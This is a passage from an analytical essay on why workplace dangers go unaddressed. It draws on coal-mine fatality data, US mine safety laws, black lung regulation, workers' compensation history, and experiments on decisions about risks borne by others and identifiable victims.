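Aldrich gives these deaths per thousand coal miners a year:

| | 1890–1894 | 1900–1904 |
|---|---|---|
| American anthracite (hard coal) | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| American bituminous (soft coal) | 2.52 | 3.53 |
| Great Britain | 1.61 | 1.28 |

In ten years, the death rate in American bituminous mines rose by 40% while the British rate fell by 20%. By the early 1900s, an American bituminous miner was almost three times as likely to die at work as a British one.

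Aldrich attributes much of the gap to geology and prices. British coal was deep and expensive, so companies tried to extract nearly all of it and used waste rock to hold up the roof. Their miners worked close together, where managers could supervise them, and did little blasting. American coal was plentiful and near the surface. Companies left pillars of coal to support the roof and had miners work in separate rooms, where supervision was difficult. The miners did a lot of blasting, and since most were paid by the ton, they often put output ahead of safety.

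American companies also faced little legal liability for workers' deaths. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed in accidents recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. In the model's terms, the internalized share was very low. The British government had also inspected mines since 1850. Miners were manual workers in both countries, so class explains little of the gap, though differences in their political power may explain some of it.

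### Explosions and roof falls

An explosion of gas or coal dust can kill everyone in a mine within minutes, while a roof fall usually kills the one or two men working under it. In most years, roof falls killed more American miners than explosions did, but each death drew mostly local attention.

The worst mining disaster in American history was an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, that killed 362 men in December 1907. More than 3,000 American miners died that year, according to The Master Blog's *10 Things You Didn't Know About Mining Law* (2010), an informal source. If that is right, Monongah accounted for less than one in eight of the year's mining deaths.

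Aldrich says Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 because disastrous explosions were becoming more frequent. The Bureau studied how to prevent them, and between the world wars explosions were the one danger in underground coal mining that clearly declined, which Aldrich credits to the Bureau's technology. Underground safety as a whole improved only modestly. Roof bolts, steel rods that pin layers of rock together, did not spread until after the Second World War.

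This fits the idea that disasters attract research and daily deaths do not, but explosions may also have been an easier problem for a central laboratory. Safer explosives and powdered limestone, which stops coal dust from exploding, work in any mine, but preventing roof falls depended on thousands of men in separate rooms deciding when to stop digging and set a timber. Owners also had a financial reason to care more about explosions, which could wreck the whole mine.

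It was also much easier to blame a miner for his own death in a roof fall, since he might have failed to prop up the roof, than to blame hundreds of men who died together. The Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*, from a group critical of industry lobbying, quotes a trade paper that in 1905 blamed 99% of mining accidents on the men's carelessness or wilful negligence.

### The laws that followed disasters

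Federal mine safety law developed slowly, as the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* shows. Its publisher, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), now regulates American mines.

| Year | What Congress provided | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | A Bureau of Mines to do research | Any right to inspect mines |
| 1941 | A right for federal inspectors to enter coal mines | Any federal safety rules |
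| 1947 | The first federal safety standards, for one year | Any means of enforcing them |
| 1952 | Annual inspections of some underground mines, and power to order miners out of imminent danger | Fines for breaking safety standards |
| 1969 | Four inspections a year underground, fines for all violations, and health standards | An enforcement agency separate from the department that promoted mining |
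| 1977 | MSHA, within the Department of Labor | |

The 1941 law followed six explosions in 1940 that killed 276 men. Aldrich finds it ironic that explosions finally brought federal inspection, since they were the only danger that had been declining.

The 1952 Act explicitly concentrated on preventing major disasters. It exempted surface mines and mines with fewer than 15 employees, and Congress did not cover small underground mines until 1966. A falling roof could kill a miner as easily in a small mine as in a large one, but an explosion in a small mine could not kill a hundred people. Small mines were also costly to inspect, and their owners were less able to afford new equipment, so Congress may have had other reasons for the exemption besides its focus on disasters.

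The Act had no obvious effect on everyday accidents. Aldrich's figures show that injuries per million hours worked fell by 19% in coal mining between 1950 and 1960, compared with 18% in manufacturing, which the Act did not cover.

On 20 November 1968, an explosion near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Thirteen months later, Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act. The Act introduced criminal penalties for wilful violations, let miners request an inspection, and provided benefits for those disabled by black lung disease, according to MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act passed*. (An MSHA page dates the Act's enactment to 30 March 1970, which is when the safety provisions took effect.)

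Farmington killed about a fifth as many people as Monongah but led to a much stronger law, so the death toll explains the response no better here than it does for shipwrecks. The miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, probably accounts for part of the difference. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, describes organized labour as instrumental in the Act's passage. Congress was also becoming more willing to regulate work generally, and in 1970 it created a safety agency for other industries.

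### How mines respond to one death and to many

The statistical study *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that government inspections and penalties increased after a fatality, and the rate of less severe accidents fell by 10%. After a disaster, that rate fell by 23% at mines in the same state, and deaths fell by 68%.

The drop after a single death may be partly luck, because a mine tends to have a better year after an unusually bad one. Luck is less of a problem for the disaster figures, which cover other mines in the state. They suggest that a disaster makes managers more careful even at mines where nobody died. They do not show that each death in a disaster has a larger effect than a death that occurs alone, since a disaster involves many deaths at once.

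A later version of the study, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, estimated that productivity was 11% lower in the second year after a disaster and accident rates were 18–80% lower. The output lost to this caution was worth about two and a half times as much as the extra safety, using standard values for lives and injuries. An economist could conclude that mines overreact to disasters, but miners might answer that the standard values, which come from studies of danger pay, are too low.

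Ownership also seems to affect safety. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety deteriorated dramatically in American coal mines under publicly listed companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. They suggest that private owners' ties to local communities are part of the explanation. An owner who lives near the miners' families may find the miners' deaths harder to ignore, even though he is not exposed to the danger himself. Shareholders of a listed company also know less about what its managers are doing, which could make its mines less safe even if the shareholders cared just as much about the miners.

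### Union and non-union mines

If victims' power improves safety, union miners should be safer than nonunion miners. The United Mine Workers has safety committees that inspect mines, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut down dangerous sections.

Morantz compared union and non-union underground bituminous mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Her data covered 2,645 mines, and the unionized share fell from 18.4% to 8.9% over the period. She controlled for each mine's size, age, productivity, region and mining method, the size of its owner, and its recent injuries and penalties.

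Union mines had about 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations (95% confidence interval 14–32%), and about 65% fewer deaths (29–83%). The interval for deaths is wide because only 353 miners died in these mines in 18 years. Even without the controls, Morantz's averages imply that miners in union mines were about half as likely to die for the same amount of work.

Union mines also reported 35% more injuries of other kinds, such as strains. Morantz thinks the most likely reason is that non-union miners report fewer of their minor injuries, perhaps because they fear reprisals. Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries. Anyone who compared only total injuries would have concluded that unions made mines slightly more dangerous.

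The main difficulty is that miners do not unionize at random. Most researchers think that dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, in which case Morantz's figures understate the benefit. But owners who neglect safety may also be good at keeping unions out, which would make the figures overstate it. Union miners were also older than non-union miners, and Morantz had no data on age, experience or pay at each mine.

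In the 164 mines that gained or lost a union, deaths were still about 62% lower when they were unionized, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Morantz puts little weight on these results because more than half of these mines had gone through a major disruption, such as a closure, a change of owner or a collapse in output, around the time their union status changed.

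The timing also complicates the case for victims' power. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no safety benefit from unions, although the miners' union had helped to pass the 1969 Act. In Morantz's data, the benefit for traumatic injuries was small before 1999 and exceeded 30% afterwards. Her preferred explanation is that the union needed many years to train members to use their new legal rights. She considers more frequent inspections of union mines a less likely cause, because the difference in inspections was greatest at small mines, whereas the union's apparent effect was greatest at large ones. The evidence therefore supports the claim that organized workers can make a mine safer, but a union alone was apparently not enough.

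### Black lung and the silica rule

Black lung is an incurable scarring of the lungs caused by coal and rock dust. It usually takes years to develop, so no single day's dust produces an identifiable victim. According to figures cited by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the disease caused or contributed to about 75,000 deaths between 1970 and 2016. That is about 1,600 a year, roughly 80 times the 20 or so a year from accidents in the mines Morantz studied. The comparison is inexact because the two figures cover different groups, and many of the sick had breathed the dust before 1969.

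Lawmakers sometimes addressed slow disease too. The 1969 Act dealt with dust as well as explosions, and black lung then became much rarer. Among miners with at least 25 years' experience, the share with the disease fell from about a third in the 1970s to 7% by 1999, according to News From The States.

Black lung has since returned in central Appalachia. NPR's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026) reported that X-rays taken over the past five years found the disease in 32.5% of miners there with at least 25 years underground. The screening is voluntary, so the true rate could be higher or lower, but clinics have also diagnosed thousands of new cases. The Los Angeles Times' *After decades of delays and broken promises, coal miners hail rule* (2023) reported that one in twenty long-serving miners in the region had the most disabling form, and that some had it in their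 forties.

Part of the cause is geological. Companies have used up the thick seams and now cut through more rock to reach thin ones, which releases silica, a dust about 20 times as toxic as coal dust. In 1974, federal health experts recommended limiting silica to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, but half a century later the limit for miners was still about 100. Construction workers already had the stricter limit, although their social status was hardly higher than that of miners. The Los Angeles Times blames the delay partly on lobbying by coal and other industries.

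MSHA finally adopted the 50-microgram limit in April 2024 and estimated that it would prevent 85 deaths among coal miners, up from 63 over 60 years in its first proposal. Reporters had documented more than 4,000 cases of severe disease since 2010, but MSHA excluded the clinics' data because peer-reviewed risk models did not yet include it, according to NPR's *New federal safety rules on silica dust aim to protect miners' lungs* (2024). Poor traceability can therefore weaken the case for a rule even after doctors have identified the victims.

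A federal appeals court suspended the rule on 11 April 2025, three days before coal companies had to comply, while it considered legal challenges from the mining industry. In November 2026, MSHA proposed a revision and invited comments until 11 January 2027. The old limit of about 100 micrograms still applies, according to Grist's *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*.

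The revision would keep the limit of 50 micrograms but make it harder to enforce. WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) reports that mines could decide how often to test the air, and that MSHA would fine them only based on its own samples. A sample would have to exceed the limit by 21%, so mines could reach about 60 micrograms without a penalty. New miners outside the coal industry would no longer have to take an initial medical exam, although sick miners often need one to prove that their work caused the disease. The National Black Lung Association calls the changes an earlier death sentence, while the Department of Labor calls them practical and risk-based.

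Coal companies would save $2.43 million a year. At $11 million per statistical life, that is worth one death every four and a half years. By MSHA's own estimate, the 2024 rule would prevent about 1.4 deaths a year among coal miners, so the revision would cost more than it saved in coal mining if it gave up more than about a sixth of that benefit. (This ignores illness, which would strengthen the case against the revision, and the long delay before the deaths, which would weaken it.)

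Emily Sarver, a mining expert at Virginia Tech, wants a stricter limit but would rather see the proposed revision go ahead than have miners wait several more years for one. She told Grist that the 2024 rule's sampling scheme was chaotic because it relied on many different laboratories.

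## What happened when compensation laws made employers pay

Around 1900, a coal company paid little or nothing to the family of a miner killed at work, partly because of the rules courts applied to workplace accidents. Congress and most state legislatures changed those rules between 1908 and 1921. Mills and mines still employed much the same kind of people, but injuries to those workers now cost employers several times as much. If employers respond to what injuries cost them, regardless of the victims' status, they should have spent more on safety after the change.

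### Three ways to avoid paying

Under the old law, an injured worker had to prove that his employer's failure to take due care had caused the injury. Even then, the employer owed nothing if he proved any of the three defences that railroads used against their workers' claims. Fishback and Kantor (2000) give an example of each in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*. A steeplejack who fell had accepted that danger when he took the job (assumption of risk). A miner hurt in a roof fall could not recover if another miner had propped the roof badly (the fellow-servant rule). A motorman who took a bend too fast and hit a wall had helped cause his own injury (contributory negligence).

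The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner argue that these defences encouraged safety. A worker who could not recover damages for a colleague's carelessness had a reason to report it, and one who knew the risks could spend his danger pay on insurance. But insurers found it hard to sell accident cover to individual workers, because they could not tell which workers were more likely to make a claim. Only about 10% of working-class families in a federal survey from 1917–1919 had accident insurance.

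In the surveys of fatal accidents that Fishback and Kantor collected, the share of families who received nothing from the employer ranged from 22% in Minnesota to 61% in Illinois. The average payment, counting these families, was 0.56 of a year's earnings. According to Fishback, families who did receive something typically got about a year's income.

Few of these payments came from a court. *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* gives an estimate that at most 15% of injured employees ever recovered damages under the common law, although working conditions or the employer's negligence contributed to 70% of injuries. The 70% figure is doubtful, since the studies Fishback and Kantor cite found the employer at fault in 0.2% to 48% of cases. A lawsuit could take four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the defendant. Families in Pennsylvania told a government researcher that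 it was useless to try because the employers were too powerful.

At a 5% discount rate, a man with twenty years of work ahead of him stood to earn the equivalent of about 12.5 years' pay. A payment of 0.56 of a year's pay is 4.5% of that, so the internalized share was about 4.5%, or less if his life was worth more to his family than his wages. In the earlier model of care, a firm with an internalized share of 5% spent nothing on safety. (Real employers also had to offer some danger pay, so their reasons for caution were not quite this weak.)

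### From proving fault to automatic payment

Congress changed the law for railroad workers first. According to Aldrich, the employers' liability law of 1908 raised what a railroad paid for a worker's death to about $2,000. Claimants still had to prove negligence, but the law sharply limited the three defences.

The states then went further by dropping the question of fault. Under workers' compensation, an employer pays benefits on a fixed scale for any injury that arises from the job, and the worker gives up the right to sue for negligence. Aldrich counts 44 states that passed such laws between 1911 and 1921, while Fishback and Kantor count 43. New York's courts struck down a compulsory law in 1911, so most states let employers choose whether to join. Employers were still under pressure to join, because those who stayed out lost all three defences.

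New Jersey's 1911 law became a model for others. It gave a widow with two children 45% of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, and $100 for the funeral. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, value this at about 2.5 years' income. Benefits were worth more than five years' income in Washington, New York and three other states, and about two years' income in Georgia, Vermont and Virginia. Far fewer bereaved families received nothing. In 1915, the share was only 3% in Ohio and 9% in Connecticut.

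For the man with twenty years of work ahead of him, New Jersey's payment raised the internalized share from 4.5% to about 20%, and the most generous states raised it to 40% or more. At 20%, the firm in the model spends $0.69 million on care and halves its risk. Nonfatal injuries were much more common than deaths, so total costs rose by less, with benefits and medical expenses for all accidents rising by 75–200% as a share of wages.

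### Why employers agreed to pay more

In *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (2000), Fishback and Kantor show that employers, unions and insurers all expected to gain from these laws.

The old rules were already becoming less favourable to employers. In 1900, seven states restricted employers' use of the three defences against workers outside the railroads, and by 1911, 23 did. Over the same years, workplace accident cases in state supreme courts roughly tripled, from 154 to 490. Employers could not predict which injured worker would persuade a jury to award a large sum, and many preferred a higher but steadier cost. They could not arrange this privately, because courts refused to enforce agreements, made before an accident, in which workers gave up the right to sue.

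Employers also recovered some of the money by paying lower wages. Nonunion coal miners' wages fell enough to offset the higher benefits completely, and nonunion lumber workers also lost much of the gain. Union members kept most of it, which explains their leaders' enthusiasm for the laws. Nonunion workers may still have been better off, since they were now insured and didn't need to save as much in case of an accident. According to an Independent Institute review of Fishback and Kantor's book, only the 3–15% of victims who had won large awards did better under the old system.

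Insurers wanted to sell the new policies. Their premiums for workers' compensation rose from zero in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, nearly three times what Fishback and Kantor estimate they lost on the old liability policies. But they opposed proposals for state insurance funds, which would have taken this business from them.

So the small groups with a lot at stake, which Olson expected to win political contests, were mostly on the same side, but they fought over how much to pay. According to *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930*, employers in dangerous industries held benefits down, while organized labour helped to raise them. The workers most likely to be hurt therefore did not necessarily get the best terms, unless they had a strong union.

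Compensation laws could give employers a new reason to prevent accidents even if wages fell to pay for the benefits. An employer who recovered the average cost of compensation through lower wages could still save money by having fewer accidents, as long as his own premium fell when fewer of his workers were hurt.

### Comparing the states

Chelius, in *The Control of Industrial Accidents*, quotes a Massachusetts law of 1877 that required factories to guard dangerous belts, shafts and gears, yet Aldrich says that American machines were still largely unguarded in 1900. After the compensation laws, large companies fitted guards, hired safety engineers and set up committees of workers and managers. In the steel industry, deaths fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939.

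The decline in steel accidents could have had other causes. Aldrich points out that factories were also switching to electric power, which improved the lighting and removed some dangerous belts and shafts, and that fewer workers were new to their jobs. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from the law's.

States passed compensation laws at different times, which helps with this problem. New Jersey and Wisconsin passed theirs in 1911, Pennsylvania in 1915, Virginia in 1918, North Carolina in 1929 and Mississippi only in 1948. A wartime boom or a new kind of motor would affect states with and without a law. If deaths fell more in the states that had just adopted a law, the law is a likely reason. Economists call this a natural experiment, because the legislatures unintentionally created something like a treatment group and a control group.

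Chelius used this method in 1976 to study deaths in machinery accidents, excluding motor vehicles, in 26 states from 1900 to 1940. About 87% of these deaths happened at work. The data came from standard death certificates, so changes in how employers reported accidents could not easily distort them. After controlling for each state's safety regulations, he found that both employers' liability laws and workers' compensation reduced the death rate.

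Chelius divided deaths by the size of the labour force, which is a poor guide to how many hours people spent near machines. Fishback and Kantor warn that this error could obscure the real changes in risk. David Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 and found the same reduction using Chelius's method, but with other methods the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Buffum also found that the federal liability law reduced accident rates on the railroads.

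Strong unions and large, productive manufacturers both hastened the adoption of compensation laws, and either might have made factories safer without them. Buffum controlled for union membership, firm size, and the shares of workers who were foreign-born or illiterate, and Chelius's result held in its original form.

If that result is right, it is good evidence that cost matters separately from status. A machine operator in 1920 had about the same place in society as one in 1910, and his employer was no more likely to be injured by the machines himself. But the worker had gained a claim to payment, a modest form of victim power, which gave his employer a reason to protect him even without respecting him or fearing for his safety.

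### Why coal mining became more dangerous

In coal mining, by contrast, the laws seem to have increased deaths. Fishback studied death rates in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for mining regulations, the price of coal, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. The death rate was 20% higher under employers' liability laws and 28% higher under workers' compensation. An earlier version of his study found somewhat smaller increases, and Buffum, using his own sample, found increases of 25% and 19%.

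Fishback and Kantor explain this by moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. A miner paid by the ton could earn more by filling his car before setting new roof props. If the roof then fell on him, the company could blame him and pay nothing under the old law. The new law entitled him to compensation even if he was at fault, so he had less to lose by hurrying.

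Compensation could lead a miner to take more risks even if he would not risk his life for his widow's pension. Only one in 50 to 100 of these accidents was fatal, and a miner in a hurry probably thought of bruises or a broken leg. Better reporting may account for some of the increase, though deaths are hard to hide.

The company could have hired more supervisors to stop miners from taking such risks, but it was cheaper for coal companies to pay for the extra injuries than to prevent them. A mine foreman needed a whole day to walk to sixty men in their separate rooms, whereas a factory foreman could speak to sixty in two hours or watch them all from a catwalk. A factory owner could also bolt a guard over a blade once and leave it there, but a mine roof changes as the men dig.

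Hunt and Dillender (2017), in *Workers' Compensation*, describe a similar division in a study of four groups of New Jersey railroad workers after the state introduced workers' compensation in 1911. Injuries fell among those who worked outside, who had few easy ways to protect themselves, and rose among those who worked inside, who could protect themselves easily.

Coal companies may have put more effort into safety even as the death rate rose. The Stonega Coke and Coal Company paid more attention to safety after Virginia's law took effect, and mines that trained their men or set up first-aid teams got cheaper insurance. But Fishback and Kantor think the extra effort was either cosmetic or too small.

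They also conclude that the miners were no worse off, having chosen to trade safety for higher earnings. This would be more convincing if each miner had endangered only himself, but in their own example of the fellow-servant rule, a miner is hurt because a colleague propped the roof badly.

Machinery deaths fell after the switch while coal deaths rose, and Hunt and Dillender still regard the overall effect on safety as an open question. But the difference between the industries is consistent with the theory that making employers pay works best where they can prevent accidents more cheaply than workers can.

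### A machine guard in a large firm and a small one

Employers rarely pay compensation directly. Most buy insurance, so the law gives them a reason to prevent accidents only if the premium depends on how many they have. Adjusting a firm's premium to its own accident record is called experience rating.

Suppose that a stamping press has a 1% chance each year of crushing a worker's hand, and that the injury does $100,000 of harm. A guard costing $300 a year would prevent the injury, and it is worth buying because it avoids $1,000 of expected harm a year. Suppose also that injured workers recovered $10,000 on average under the old law and receive $50,000 under the new one. In this example, a large firm's insurance premium depends entirely on its own injury record, while a small firm's record determines only 10% of its premium.

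| | Yearly saving from the guard | Cost of the guard | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm, uninsured, old law | $100 | $300 | No |
| Large firm, compensation | $500 | $300 | Yes |
| Small firm, compensation | $50 | $300 | No |

Compensation leads the large firm to buy the guard but leaves the small firm with even less reason to buy one than before, although their presses are equally dangerous.

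The insurer has a good reason for treating the firms differently. A small firm with one unguarded press has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. If the insurer raised the premium after an accident to recover the full $50,000, it could put the firm out of business. Aldrich says that small companies paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate, and that the new laws therefore had little effect on them.

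Inspection partly solves the problem. If the insurer takes $350 off the premium of any firm that fits the guard, the small firm will buy it, and the insurer still gains because it avoids $500 in expected claims. Early insurers did inspect workplaces and adjust premiums this way, though they judged differences in risk between workplaces less accurately than differences between industries.

Experience rating can also reward employers for discouraging claims. The large firm would save the same $500 if it left the press unguarded and persuaded the injured worker not to claim. Roberts, Burton and Bodah (2005), in *Workplace Injuries and Diseases*, mention a survey of employers in Quebec which found that experience rating led them both to improve safety and to fight claims. A fall in claims therefore does not by itself show that a workplace has become safer.

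### Benefits and deaths in recent decades

The best-known modern estimate is larger than one might expect from the mixed historical results. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on deaths at work and estimated that death rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. Every state had a compensation law by 1982, so they extrapolated this figure from differences in benefits rather than comparing workers who had benefits with workers who had none. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways that affect safety.

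Fishback and Kantor note, however, that most studies of less serious injuries find more reported injuries where benefits are higher. Higher benefits may make workers less careful about injuries they expect to survive, but they also give workers more reason to report a sprain. Employers also save more by preventing a death than a sprain. According to the model in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, higher benefits should raise injury rates less in large firms, whose premiums depend more on their injury records.

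Texas still lets private employers opt out of workers' compensation. Hunt and Dillender describe a 1996 study that found similar death rates at firms inside and outside the system. Firms outside it can be sued for negligence without the old defences, and most of the large ones have their own injury plans. Injuries therefore cost both groups more than they cost employers in 1900, so the similar death rates don't show that compensation makes no difference.

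### The injuries and diseases that employers still do not pay for

Compensation still covers only a fraction of the harm. Hunt and Dillender cite an estimate that work-related injuries cost the United States $250 billion in 2007. Compensation benefits in 1995 were about $44 billion in 1996 dollars by Fishback's figures, or roughly $58 billion at 2007 prices. If benefits in 2007 were similar, they covered a little under a quarter of the cost. Injured workers, their families, health insurers and taxpayers bore most of the rest.

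Even workers who receive benefits lose money. *Adding Inequality to Injury*, a report by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, cites a study of New Mexico workers who received compensation for lost wages. Over the ten years after the injury, they still earned an average of 15% less than they otherwise would have. Many others never apply for benefits; in a Michigan survey, most workers with work-related injuries had not. Some fear their employer's reaction, and others do not want to have to prove that their work caused the injury.

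Proof is much harder for disease than for accidents. The first compensation laws dealt with accidents. California began to cover occupational disease in 1915, 23 states covered at least some diseases by 1939, and every state had some coverage by the 1980s. *Adding Inequality to Injury* estimates that about 50,000 Americans die each year from past exposure to hazards at work, such as asbestos and silica, roughly ten times the number who die from injuries on the job.

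Experience rating does little to prevent these deaths, even when the families claim. A crushed hand raises the firm's premium within a few years, when the managers who left the guard off the machine may still be in charge. If dust takes thirty years to kill a worker, the compensation will not affect the premium until long after managers have decided whether to buy a ventilation fan.

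## Experiments and voting records on risks borne by others

Compensation laws made workers' injuries more expensive for employers, and the results suggest that this cost affects investment in safety. Those results do not show how people treat a danger that falls entirely on someone else. An experimenter can test this by offering people the same gamble and changing only who bears the loss. If being exposed to a risk makes people more careful, they should take fewer chances with their own money and health than with a stranger's.

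### Choosing a gamble for someone else

Most people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning it, which economists call loss aversion. Suppose someone counts each dollar lost as heavily as λ dollars won. She will accept a coin toss that wins her G or loses her L if

G > λL.

If her λ is 2, she turns down a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100, but she accepts it if her λ is 1.2.

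*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this aversion weakens when the loss is someone else's. The participants were a random sample of the Danish population, rather than the students used in many such experiments, and real money depended on their choices. When none of the gambles could lead to a loss, people chose the same way for others as for themselves. When losses were possible, people took more risk when choosing for others than for themselves, as if their λ were lower.

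This may not support self-exposure, because taking more risk for someone else is not necessarily careless. The toss above is worth $25 on average, so accepting many of them for a friend will probably make the friend richer. Andersson and colleagues suggest that loss aversion is a bias caused by emotion, and that people feel this emotion less when deciding for others. By that reasoning, a manager who felt no fear might spend about the efficient amount on safety, and a frightened one might spend more.

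The Danish result is also atypical. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney's *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between choices for oneself and for others. Another meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found at most a very small average difference.

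The results behind these averages differ by type of choice. In medical decisions, people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves. When choosing for someone else, they are more likely to pick a treatment that prevents a painful or deadly illness, and to refuse one that could itself kill the patient. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) starts from a theory that could explain this. In this theory, people choosing for others follow what society values, which is sometimes boldness but is usually caution in matters of physical safety.

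Fear of blame may also make people careful. *Self-other differences in decision making under risk* reports two studies in which people were more inclined to choose a safer gain when deciding for someone else, perhaps because that person could blame them if a gamble failed. Other experiments have found that people take fewer risks for others when they have to justify the result. Victims have a little power over decision makers if they can demand such a justification.

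People seem to be at least as careful with others' physical safety as with their own, so indifference to strangers alone is unlikely to explain why railroad managers neglected brakemen. The managers probably had another reason, most obviously money, which most of these experiments leave out.

### When the chooser profits from the risk

Suppose an adviser can bet a client's money on a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $150, so that the client would lose $25 on average. If the adviser earns a flat fee, even slight concern for the client is enough to make her refuse. But if her employer pays her a bonus of 10% of whatever her clients win and takes nothing back when they lose, she expects to earn $5 from the toss. She will then refuse only if each dollar of the client's expected loss matters more to her than 20 cents of her own.

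Like the adviser with the bonus, a factory owner who saves the price of a machine guard gains from a risk that others bear. Experiments in which the chooser has nothing to gain are therefore a poor guide to how the owner will behave, and the small sums at stake in a laboratory make them even less reliable.

Firms also divide up decisions that a laboratory participant makes alone. A director may set the maintenance budget without knowing which repairs the plant manager will postpone, and the plant manager may feel that he had no choice with that budget. The plant could therefore be dangerous even if both are considerate people.

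### Known victims and statistical victims

In a donation experiment, participants keep whatever they do not give away, so helping someone else costs them money. Most of these experiments test an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with coins for her. But if Massachusetts hospitals deteriorate for lack of a sales tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, he wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

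The girl is a known victim, while the hospital patients are statistical victims, because nobody can say which of them will die. In another version of Schelling's contrast, from an article quoted on Econlib, a community may spend millions of dollars to rescue someone trapped in a mine, yet refuse to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. Schelling did not think this was irrational, since abandoning a particular person in distress is different from accepting a small risk on the road. The term "value of statistical life" also comes from his essay. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, writes that Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problem of pricing lives by pricing risks, but only made that problem harder.

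The miner's case fits poorly with the elite-victim hypothesis, because he is a manual worker and the community spends far more to save him than it would to protect its own drivers, some of whom are presumably rich.

Schelling's idea is hard to test because a known victim usually comes with a photograph or a story, and people may be responding to that. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed this information. Participants who had kept their money in a game could give some to others who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by number. They gave more if the loser's number had already been drawn than if it was about to be drawn. In a second experiment, people gave more towards a house for a poor family if the letter said that the charity had already selected the family, although neither version of the letter identified the family.

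The best-known experiment used a photograph and a story. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, approached 121 people sitting alone in the student center of a Pennsylvania university and paid them $5 to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the $5 to Save the Children. Some letters contained facts about hunger in Africa, and others had a picture and description of one little girl. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average gifts were:

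| | Facts about hunger | One girl |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| With the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson halved gifts to the girl and hardly changed gifts to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought makes people discount their sympathy for a known victim without creating any for statistical victims. However, participants who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the facts, which counts against an explanation based on sympathy.

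Later experiments suggest that the effect is much smaller than this, if it exists. Across 41 comparisons from 13 articles, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping is 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.10), equivalent to a difference in helping of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If gifts varied as much as they did in the Pennsylvania experiment, identifying the victim would add about 20 cents, compared with $1.66 there. The correlation was 0.10 when the experimenters identified a single person. When they identified a group, people gave slightly less than to unidentified victims, though this could have been due to chance.

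Two large replications later failed to find the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment from *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim had accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original, but accounted for none in the replication, where the confidence interval ruled out more than 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different experiment, in which people had given more to a single identified victim. They published their plan in advance, tested 2,003 Americans online, and did not find the effect either.

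Even a strong identifiable victim effect would explain rescues better than prevention. When a railroad decides whether to buy brakes, nobody knows who will die without them, so a senator who often takes the train is as much a statistical victim as the brakeman. Known victims can influence only later decisions, after newspapers have printed their names and their families have gone to Congress. By then, officials may also act because they fear blame, and companies because they fear lawsuits, even if they feel no sympathy for the dead.

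Research on known victims may still help to explain why mine explosions attract more attention than roof falls. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes of the effect, and their results suggested that the share of a group at risk matters. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of millions. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran ten studies with 9,187 participants and found that the proportion of people a project would rescue was easier to judge than its other features. An explosion that kills most of a shift may therefore seem worse than the same number of roof-fall deaths spread across a coalfield.

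### Members of Congress with sons of draft age

Votes on conscription provide the closest test of self-exposure among real decision-makers. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) studied these votes in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974, a period covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The researchers used census records, obituaries and biographies to find the age and sex of legislators' children.

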